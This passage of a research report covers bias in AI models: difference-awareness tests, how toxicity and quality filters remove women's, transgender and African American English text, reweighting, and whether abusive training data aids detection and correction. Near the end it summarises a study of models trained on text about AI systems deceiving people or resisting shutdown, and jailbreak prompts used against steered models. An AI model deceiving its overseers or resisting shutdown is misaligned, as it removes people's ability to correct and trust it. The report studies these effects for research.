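On questions where a difference between groups matters, *A* is the number of times the model picks the right group, *B* the number of times it picks the wrong one, and *C* the number of times it treats them alike. On questions where it should treat the groups alike, *D* and *E* are the numbers of times it singles out one group or the other. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions of the first kind right and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the second kind. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75.

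Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o were close to perfect on older tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on difference awareness or contextual awareness, where guessing would score 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompting a model to avoid bias usually made its difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions where none mattered.

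Newer models have the same problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, retested ten models on the four sets of questions about values. When they asked each model to reconsider its answers, in most cases with an instruction to avoid bias, average difference awareness fell in 33 of 40 comparisons. GPT-5.6-Luna's score on questions about affirmative action dropped from 77% to 25%. Making the model decide whether group membership mattered before answering raised that score to 90%. But it decided that group membership mattered in 97% of those questions, when it mattered in only half, and its accuracy over the whole set fell from 60% to 52%.

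*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that changing only the prompt moved Gemma 2's difference awareness score on the affirmative action questions from 0.02 to 0.83. The questions are also open to dispute. One asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit black Americans as management analysts, and the answer scored as correct is yes. An opponent of affirmative action would consider no the correct answer. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that match their own values instead of averaging all eight. They also say that their questions reflect American or Western norms and include no medical cases, so a high score would be of very little use to the hospital or the Indian admissions service.

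The results count against debiasing training data by evening out how it represents different groups. Balancing men and women in sentences about nurses could make a model less likely to stereotype, but also worse at reporting who actually works as a nurse, which Wang and colleagues count as a failure. A developer that wants to serve both a labour economist and a recruiter has to let the model learn the real proportions and then control, mostly through adaptation, when they affect an answer.

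### What a common standard can still do

Some standards should still apply to every use. No honest user wants a skin-disease tool that works worse on darker skin, or an assistant that insults people for their religion unprompted. People who disagree about how errors should be distributed can still agree that a system should make fewer of them. The minimum proposed earlier for all training data rests on this kind of agreement.

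Fewer errors also reduce the conflict between the measures. If the test in the first table correctly flagged 99% of the people it is meant to find and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, its precision would be 0.99 for group A and 0.96 for group B. The gap would shrink from 22 percentage points to about three. Collecting more images of dark skin is therefore a good rule for almost any medical use, whichever measure a hospital prefers. Tools like COMPAS can't reduce the conflict this way, because nobody can predict reoffending nearly that accurately.

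Shared tests are useful even when they are crude. A small clinic that can't write 16,000 questions can still use someone else's to compare two models. But people may stop looking for bias once a model passes. In Demir and colleagues' experiments, one method did well on multiple-choice tests and much worse when the model wrote freely, which is how most people use models.

A deployer left to choose its own measure of bias can pick the one that makes its system look best. Northpointe defended COMPAS with a measure on which the tool did well, and a lender or a recruitment firm could do the same. A common standard could address this without imposing one measure on everyone, by requiring anyone whose system makes decisions about people to publish the base rate, both error rates and the precision for each group. The lender would still choose which of these to equalise, but its customers could see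 how that choice had disadvantaged them.

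## What a fixed filter removes, and whose language is lost

A training filter can make more mistakes about one group than another, and developers rarely publish error rates by group. In their survey of technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier single out only the Dolma team's for testing a toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. Most of the evidence on side effects comes from outside researchers who rebuilt published filters and ran them on web text.

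### Seven filters and the people they removed

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They picked out people's names, matched them to Wikidata (a public database linked to Wikipedia), and sorted the people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter would remove.

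| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
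| Quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

All five toxicity filters removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men, although the difference was negligible with Perspective. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate of mentions of Western men. The two quality filters removed mentions of men more often.

These filters don't change the overall gender balance much. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list, which removed more than any other toxicity filter. The stricter quality filter raised their share to 24.7%. The imbalance already in web text is far larger than any these filters add, at least among people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, the only people this method counts.

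But the losses are uneven across occupations. Among the Western women whom the toxicity filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not in the top five for Western women in the full samples. Among post-colonial women, those who worked as models were removed disproportionately often. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such material isn't necessarily bad, since several of these filters are meant to remove pornography.

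The filters also differ in what they remove. The C4 list mostly matched words about sex, while HateBase's five most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to". Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A quality filter can't replace these toxicity filters, because the one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged.

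### Filters before training and guardrails after it

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) extended this work from named people to sentences that mention a gender or a nationality. It tested four training filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a deployed system's inputs and outputs. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women, compared with 47.3% of those about men.

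The audit shows that the word list accounts for most of the flagged sentences about transgender people, but not how much of the web's text about them it would delete, because these percentages cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose that the filters together flag 100 of 10,000 sentences about one group and 300 of 10,000 about another. If the word list accounts for 77% of the flagged sentences in the first case and 48.5% in the second, it deletes 77 sentences about the first group and roughly 146 about the second, so the group with the higher percentage loses less text.

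The guardrail results bear more directly on the choice between early and late correction. Two of the guardrails scored about 0.5 for agreement with the C4 word list, and the third scored 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three also flagged sentences about women and transgender people more often than those about men and cisgender people, although again only among sentences that a filter had flagged. A deployer who buys a ready-made guardrail may therefore suppress the same kinds of text that the developer's filter deleted, without making any judgement about its own use.

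The filters also miss much that the guardrails would stop. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, about a third of the "unsafe" labels from Meta's Llama-Guard were for privacy, which none of these filters covers. A developer that used only these filters would not meet the minimum proposed earlier.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figures probably exaggerate how often the filters are wrong. Some of the mistakes were obvious. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

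Other cases had no obvious answer. One annotator wanted to remove an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectified sex workers. Another wrote that sex workers might feel unrepresented if a similar advertisement, for call girls in Hyderabad, were removed. A more accurate classifier wouldn't settle that disagreement, since both annotators understood the text.

### What the C4 word list deleted

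In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built in the same way but without the list of "bad words", which came from an effort to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (just under 8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), because the deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. A single listed word was enough to remove a whole page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one. The ratio rule that Gold and colleagues use avoids this problem, and so would a filter that works on single tokens.

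Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was more likely to delete pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample of deleted pages, 22% of those with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were harmless, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

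They estimated which variety of English each document was in, using a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and American census data. The list removed 42% of the documents the model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English. African American English made up only 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus.

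The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) applied the same dialect model to C4 and had three native speakers check a sample of the results. They found features of African American English in fewer than half of the texts. Their agreement with the model fell as the model's probability rose, from 44.7% for probabilities between 50% and 60% to 23% for those above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. So some of the documents behind the 42% were probably junk pages whose song titles contained a listed word.

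The finding is probably right in direction, even if not in size. Deas and colleagues also searched for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and every one was rarer after filtering with the word list. The filtering also partly achieved its purpose, since the native speakers judged a smaller share of the remaining texts to be stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to write. Dodge and colleagues nevertheless advised developers to stop using word lists on web text.

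### What a stricter threshold costs

To compare filtering thresholds, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*) scored C4 with Perspective, then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the whole corpus and three more on filtered versions. They had each model continue a prompt 25 times and checked whether any continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

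| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic continuation after a harmless prompt | Toxic continuation after a toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, so nearly everything that the strictest filter deleted was probably harmless. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 35% of the corpus and reduced the toxicity rate after harmless prompts by three percentage points. Filtering the outputs worked better. When Welbl and colleagues left the training data alone and had a separate classifier choose among up to four drafts, the rates fell to 5% and 31%. Combining this with the strictest training filter lowered them to 1% and 8%.

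To see what the models had lost, the researchers measured how well they predicted different kinds of text. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens,

*perplexity* = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *P*(token | earlier tokens) ).

The quantity inside the outer brackets is the loss, which training is meant to minimize. If a model gives each actual next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a uniform choice among four tokens. Higher perplexity means the text is less predictable to the model.

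The strictest filter raised the model's loss by 0.17 on the least toxic documents, which increased perplexity by about 19%, and by 0.9 on the most toxic, which multiplied perplexity by about two and a half. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

Filtering worsened predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about actresses. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering, and predictions for it worsened the most. The unfiltered model had more difficulty with tweets in African American English than with tweets in white-aligned English (losses of 5.53 and 4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

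Speakers of African American English also benefited from filtering. The share of continuations that human raters found toxic fell from 11% to 2% after prompts in that dialect, and from 10% to 4% after prompts in white-aligned English. With only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect, the difference between the two falls may be due to chance. Even so, the filtered model would probably have produced less abuse for a user who writes in African American English, but also interpreted their writing less accurately.

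Perspective still scored the filtered model's replies to African American English as more toxic, though the human raters found no such difference. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5. A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower that score might have removed more text about gay people without making the model's output any more civil.

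Perplexity can hide bias as well, particularly when a filter works on outputs. Suppose that a filter accepts every possible text at least a share *ε* of the time. It can then make any text at most 1/*ε* times less likely, which raises the loss per token by no more than

−ln(*ε*) / *n*

for a text of *n* tokens. A filter that blocked 99 out of 100 passages about actresses would have *ε* = 0.01. For a passage of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 4.6 / 100 = 0.046, which is hardly noticeable, even though the system would almost never write about an actress. Welbl and colleagues therefore treat a large gap between groups as evidence of bias, but not a small gap as evidence of fairness.

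### From three times worse to nearly 400

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 on harmless tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. After strong detoxification, it was nearly 400 times as high.

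This result comes from GeDi, a method that changes a finished model's outputs, though people sometimes cite it as a result about filtering training data. GeDi combines the model's probabilities for each next word with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text, and a setting controls how strongly the smaller model counts. The ratio approached 400 only as Xu and colleagues turned that setting up. They did not filter any pretraining data, and the only method they tested that changes the model through its data was fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. They also tested a method that adjusts the model's internal activity as it generates text and one that picks the least toxic of ten drafts.

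Every method made the model less toxic, but its writing got worse by more after prompts in African American English than after the white-aligned versions. Crowd workers noticed that the model tended to change the subject. With the method that adjusts internal activity, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

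Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. Abusive comments are also often aimed at minorities, so the names of those groups appear more often in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate the dialect and the names with abuse, and it makes that mistake whether a developer uses it before training or a deployer uses it afterwards. The figure of 400 therefore illustrates the risk of relying on biased labels, which is at least as great for correction in each use as for a fixed filter.

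### Quality filters and everyday English

Toxicity filters usually remove a few per cent of a corpus at most, but quality filters often remove most of it. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose writing filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used those pages to work out what the owners did and where they lived, and ran ten quality and language filters on other pages from the same sites.

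Even simple rules about length, repetition and symbols removed more pages from some social groups than others. Lucy and colleagues found that the rules DeepMind wrote for Gopher removed 47% of pages from a group of sites about women's fashion and 19% from a group about law. They removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors'. Many shop pages are lists of products that make little sense without the pictures, so removing them may be sensible. Regions differed less, with 31% of pages removed for East Asia and 26% for Northern Europe, but Lucy and colleagues also found that language filters can discard English from countries where people mix it with another language on the same page.

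Filters that favor a particular style of prose narrow the range of language further. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that rewards similarity to Wikipedia mainly keeps neutral, semi-formal Standard American English written in the third person. In the corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, a dialect model classified 0.18% of documents as African American English in a lightly filtered collection and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which selects for educational value. The second share is 200 times smaller, but the collections differ in other ways and the dialect model is unreliable.

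Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American text than white-aligned text. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a standard of quality. All these results deserve some caution, because the same dialect model had picked out the web texts in that test, at the high confidence levels where native speakers had agreed with it least. When the researchers used transcripts of real conversations instead, most of the filters were more likely to keep them than rap lyrics and tweets. But few such transcripts are online, so switching off a filter would mostly bring back song lyrics and imitations. A developer who wants everyday African American speech has to collect it.

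Developers still have good reasons to filter strictly. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models trained several times over on a small, high-quality selection consistently beat models trained once on a larger, less filtered one. A Basque study, *BERnaT* (2025), suggests that the conflict between strict filtering and varied language is weaker for larger models. Adding social media, dialect and historical texts helped its models understand non-standard Basque. Smaller models did better when they specialised in either standard or varied text, but larger ones did best with both. Developers of small models may therefore have to choose whose language to serve, while developers of large ones have less justification for leaving out non-standard text.

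### How OpenAI repaired a filter's side effect

OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, is the clearest case of a developer finding such a side effect and correcting it before release. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes classifiers that removed violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI set them to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false alarms, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to remove what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images were false alarms.

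To check the result, OpenAI trained one smaller model on the filtered images and another on the unfiltered ones. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. The company suspected that the web shows women in sexual contexts more often than men and that the classifiers might be biased. Its later *DALL·E 3 System Card* mentions the same two causes. Word counts in the captions supported the suspicion, as filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

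OpenAI used reweighting as a remedy. Suppose a filter keeps 60% of the 500 images of women in a collection and 80% of the 500 images of men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 500 | 500 |
| Images kept | 300 | 400 |
| Share of the filtered set | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| Weight | 50 / 42.9 = 1.17 | 50 / 57.1 = 0.875 |
| Weighted count | 350 | 350 |

Multiplying each image's effect on training by its weight brings the shares back to 50% each. In a real collection, nobody has labelled every picture by sex, age, occupation and everything else that a filter might disturb. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and used

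*weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)*.

In the example, a classifier given only the person's sex would give a picture of a woman a 53.8% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, because 50 / (50 + 42.9) = 0.538. The weight is 0.538 / 0.462 = 1.17, the same as before.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak. A classifier that learned exactly what the filter removes would give every surviving image the same weight, because they had all passed the filter, and would correct nothing. A weaker one detects only broad patterns, such as a shortage of women. Reweighting reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to about 1%, and the retrained model behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data.

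Reweighting restores the balance that existed before filtering, which may itself be unfair, as with the unfiltered model's male chief executives. It can't bring back the variety that the filter removed, and if the filter had removed every image of a group, no weight would help. Only the developer can make the correction, because it requires both the filtered and unfiltered data.

### Bad filters or bad rules?

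Many of the losses in these studies are mistakes by the filter's own standard. A filter meant to remove abuse should keep a page about warts, a debate on same-sex marriage or a friendly tweet in African American English, and a better classifier could keep all of them under an equally fixed rule. Welbl and colleagues say that the trade-off between toxicity and coverage of minorities may be avoidable if classifiers become less biased. OpenAI's case shows that a developer can measure a side effect and largely undo it without knowing how anyone will use the model. Letting deployers decide what to filter wouldn't remove these mistakes if their classifiers were trained on the same labels.

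A mistake made before training is still harder to reverse, as Gopher's developers pointed out. A developer can add knowledge later, as OpenAI says, but only if the developer notices the gap, still has the data and is willing to pay for more training. A fixed filter therefore needs more testing before use than a guardrail, including tests on the dialects and groups that earlier filters got wrong.

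A filter can work as its designers intended and still suit only some uses, and a better classifier would not fix that. A filter for educational value may correctly remove a chatty post in African American English that teaches nothing. The makers of the children's tutor would lose little without such posts, but a hospital that transcribes what its patients say needs a model trained on many of them. Deas and colleagues recommend that developers of medical and legal systems make sure their filters keep representative text in the dialect. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. The hospital may therefore want a model that understands the dialect but doesn't write in it, which means keeping the text in the training data and controlling the output.

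## Whether a model needs harmful data to recognise and avoid harm

The case for keeping a dialect in the training data may also apply to abusive text, if a model has to be trained on such text to recognise abuse. Some researchers also argue that training on abusive text makes a model easier to correct, so it can end up less abusive than a model trained on very little of it. The two claims need separate evidence, because a model could become better at recognising abuse without becoming easier to correct.

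### What filters do to recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to compare ways of choosing data. To test toxicity filtering, they scored documents with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. They measured how often each model wrote toxic text, then fine-tuned it to detect abuse and tested it on four sets of labelled examples. The table gives their results for a version of C4 that was not filtered with the word list.

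| Documents removed | Share of data kept | Toxic output compared with no filter | Average accuracy at recognising abuse | Accuracy on the hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | 87.5% | 82.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | 84.3% | 75.6% |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +16% | 90.1% | 85.7% |

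The last row shows results for an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. It gave the best accuracy on all four tests, and Longpre and colleagues recommend one for models meant to recognise toxicity. That advice could suit the forum's moderation tool, but the makers of the children's tutor would want a filter that removes the most toxic documents.

Recognition fell only slightly until the strictest threshold, where it fell mostly on difficult examples. Accuracy dropped by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest test, which comes from DynaHate, a collection written to fool classifiers, but by less than one point on ToxiGen. The DynaHate result is more relevant to a forum whose users disguise their insults. The loss of training text probably doesn't explain the drop, because a quality filter that kept only 46% of the data improved recognition.

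For a product that uses one model both to write and to check text, filtering still looks better on these figures. The strictest filter roughly halved toxic output, while the average error rate at recognising abuse rose by a factor of 1.4, from 11.1% to 15.7%. The comparison is rough because the errors include false alarms as well as missed abuse. Longpre and colleagues also used Perspective both to select the documents to remove and to score the output, which may exaggerate the benefit of filtering. Because of the cost, they trained each model only once.

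In DeepMind's 2021 tests of the Gopher family, larger models were better at classifying toxic comments from a few examples, but they also continued toxic prompts with more toxic text. All these models learned from the same data, so the tests show the effect of model size rather than of exposure to abuse.

### Asking a model about its own words

A model that recognises abuse can check what it is about to write. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, showed a model a sentence, asked whether it contained a threat, for example, and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

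*P*(threat | sentence) = *P*(Yes) / (*P*(Yes) + *P*(No)).

The models received a short description of each kind of abuse and no training examples. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than guessing. The largest, with 1.5 billion, agreed with Perspective 72.7% of the time on average. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, agreed 87.3% of the time.

T5's result complicates the case against filtering, because Google trained T5 on the version of C4 filtered with the word list, while OpenAI used no such list for GPT-2. The result shows that a large model can learn a good deal about abuse from the text that a crude filter keeps. The comparison with GPT-2 doesn't show that the filter helped, because T5 was also much larger and could use the text on both sides of a word.

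Schick and colleagues then used this ability to correct the model. For each new word, they ran the model once on the text so far and once with an added line announcing that the text contains abuse. If the announcement raises a word's probability from *p* to *q*, they multiply *p* by

*e*<sup>−*λ*(*q* − *p*)</sup>,

where *λ* sets the strength of the correction, and rescale the results so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the announcement raises a word from 0.10 to 0.16. With *λ* = 50, the factor is *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.05, so the word nearly disappears. Words that the announcement doesn't make more likely keep their full weight.

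On prompts that tend to draw out abuse, the strongest setting cut the share of toxic continuations from 61% to 30%. Human raters gave a smaller sample lower toxicity ratings than Perspective did, but they also found that toxicity fell by about half. The method relies on the model's own representation of abusive text, so a model that represents it more accurately might be easier to correct.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

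Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of clean text from C4 and varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. The 4chan share of the training data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice.

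They then corrected the models with fine-tuning, preference training, a prompt instruction to be respectful, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data, using Perspective scores from 0 to 100, where lower is better. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of unfinished sentences chosen to provoke toxic continuations.

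| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
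| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the 4chan posts made the model considerably more toxic. With any of the corrections, the model trained on them was less toxic than the clean model. This advantage was very small with ordinary fine-tuning but large with preference training, which matters because developers use preference training far more widely than steering. Steering worked best when 10% of the training data was toxic. At higher percentages, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's level.

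This supports the Llama 2 approach only if somebody carries out the correction. A deployer who uses the base model without correcting it gets the results in the first row of the table.

Li and colleagues also started with filtered text and added concentrated abuse, rather than comparing a filtered crawl with an unfiltered one. The smallest proportion they tried was 5%, whereas Meta estimated that about 0.2% of the English documents in Llama 2's training data were toxic. Switching off a toxicity filter may therefore add much less abusive text than the experiment did, and in different forms, such as novels and court reports.

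### Is toxicity easier to find inside the model?

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. They measure how far a concept *i* overlaps with others by its entanglement:

*E<sub>i</sub>* = the largest value of |*v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*| over all other concepts *j*,

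where each *v* is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and a value of 1 means that it shares one completely.

Steering a model away from toxicity also changes its activity along any direction that overlaps with the toxicity direction *v<sub>t</sub>*. If an engineer pushes the model's activity by an amount *α* against *v<sub>t</sub>*, its activity along another direction *v<sub>j</sub>* changes by −*α*(*v<sub>t</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*), where *v<sub>t</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>* is the overlap. If *v<sub>j</sub>* represents medical vocabulary and the overlap is 0.8, a push of 10 reduces activity along *v<sub>j</sub>* by 8, which may make the model worse at writing about medicine. With an overlap of 0.2, the reduction is only 2.

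The researchers first tested the idea in a tiny artificial model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When they added examples of a rare pattern, its entanglement fell towards the average for the others. A language model trained on little abusive text may likewise store toxicity in a direction shared with more common concepts.

In the real models, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using the activity of each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Training on 4chan raised the average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it produced more heads with high accuracy. That increase may matter more than the change in the average, because steering adjusts only the 30 most accurate heads.

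The side effects of steering fit this explanation less well. If training on abuse separates toxicity from other concepts, steering should do less damage to the other abilities of a model trained on it. Weak steering raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.03 in both models. Strong steering raised it by 0.28 in the clean model and by 0.61 in the model trained on 10% toxic data, increasing their perplexity by about 32% and 84%. Steering affected the second model more, in both toxicity and damage, so the direction the researchers found may have a stronger effect without being more separate from other concepts.

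It is therefore fairer to compare models that steering has damaged to a similar degree. The model trained on toxic data had a loss of 2.85 after medium steering, close to the clean model's 2.88 after strong steering. It was still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3), so the benefit of steering depends partly on the test. The preference training results are stronger evidence that toxic data helps, because preference training cut toxicity much further in the model trained on toxic data than in the clean model on both tests, and left the two with almost the same loss.

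Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, these prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other. The test used only 200 prompts, so that difference could be due to chance. Without steering, the prompts succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

### Later tests

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern with a different kind of harm. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they studied whether models learn to misbehave from reading about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They then asked each model to choose between a good action and a harmful one in thousands of scenarios.

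Before fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1% of the data, raised this to 51%. But after both models had the same fine-tuning and preference training, the one trained with the added documents behaved better. Tice and colleagues suggest that Li and colleagues' explanation may apply here too.

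The paper's other results suggest that bad examples are less useful. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the base model's rate of harmful choices from 45% to 31%. Adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining raised the rate to between 67% and 74%, and some of the increase survived later training. A developer adding harmful text therefore has to consider when to add it as well as how much.

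Good examples worked much better than bad ones. When the researchers added documents in which an AI system behaves well, the rate of harmful choices fell to 9%. After later training, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the rate was again 9%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Many of these documents describe an AI system that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so the model still learns what the harm is. Adding the documents to filtered data instead of ordinary data lowered the base model's rate to 4%. A model may therefore need to read about harm, but it doesn't have to learn from the examples found on the web.

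Maini and colleagues rewrote toxic web pages for a similar purpose and wanted every sentence in the new text to be safe when read alone. Such text could give a moderation tool too few examples to learn from, because the insults it has to catch appear without any explanation.

Some evidence also supports suppressing toxic text during training. The method in *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which words in the training data make a model more toxic, then limits their influence as the model learns. In the best cases, toxicity was ten times lower than in an uncensored model and three times lower than with corrections such as preference training. These figures measure what the model writes, so the method may suit the tutor without helping the moderation tool. Keeping abuse out of the training data also doesn't guarantee a harmless model, as *No Safe Dose* showed with image models.

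### Junk text and harmful text

Mohri's finding that unfiltered web text wins with enough computing power concerns text that is useless or badly written, not text that is hateful.

Mohri took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the smallest containing about 2% of the sample. He then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do best when trained on the unfiltered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on it once they had trained for long enough. He also added documents with their words shuffled, and even these mostly helped the larger models.

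For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, he projects that training on the unfiltered text would overtake training on a commonly used filtered version at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times his estimate for the pretraining of a leading model.

Mohri judged the models mainly by how well they predicted three collections of fairly clean text. He didn't adapt the models after pretraining or measure toxicity, so we can't tell from his results whether they would insult people.

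Mohri's explanation also suggests why harmful text may behave differently from junk. A large model has room to process junk separately from other text, and scrambled words are easy to tell from normal prose, but a racist essay may be fluent and well organised. He expects more damage from text that looks like good writing but teaches something wrong, such as many pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France. In a small check of Common Crawl, he found that pages supporting the correct answers to factual questions outnumbered those contradicting them by more than ten to one, but pages contradicting stereotypes may not have such a majority.

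### Why stereotypes may be different

Li and colleagues think their approach could work for broader kinds of bias, but they tested it only on toxicity as measured by Perspective, which may miss politely worded contempt.

Schick and colleagues tested models for stereotypes, using pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. They applied their correction to two sizes of BERT, an early language model trained on Wikipedia and books, and to RoBERTa, a similar model also trained on web pages.

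| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.5 | 56.8 |
| BERT-large | 59.7 | 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | 65.5 | 58.8 |

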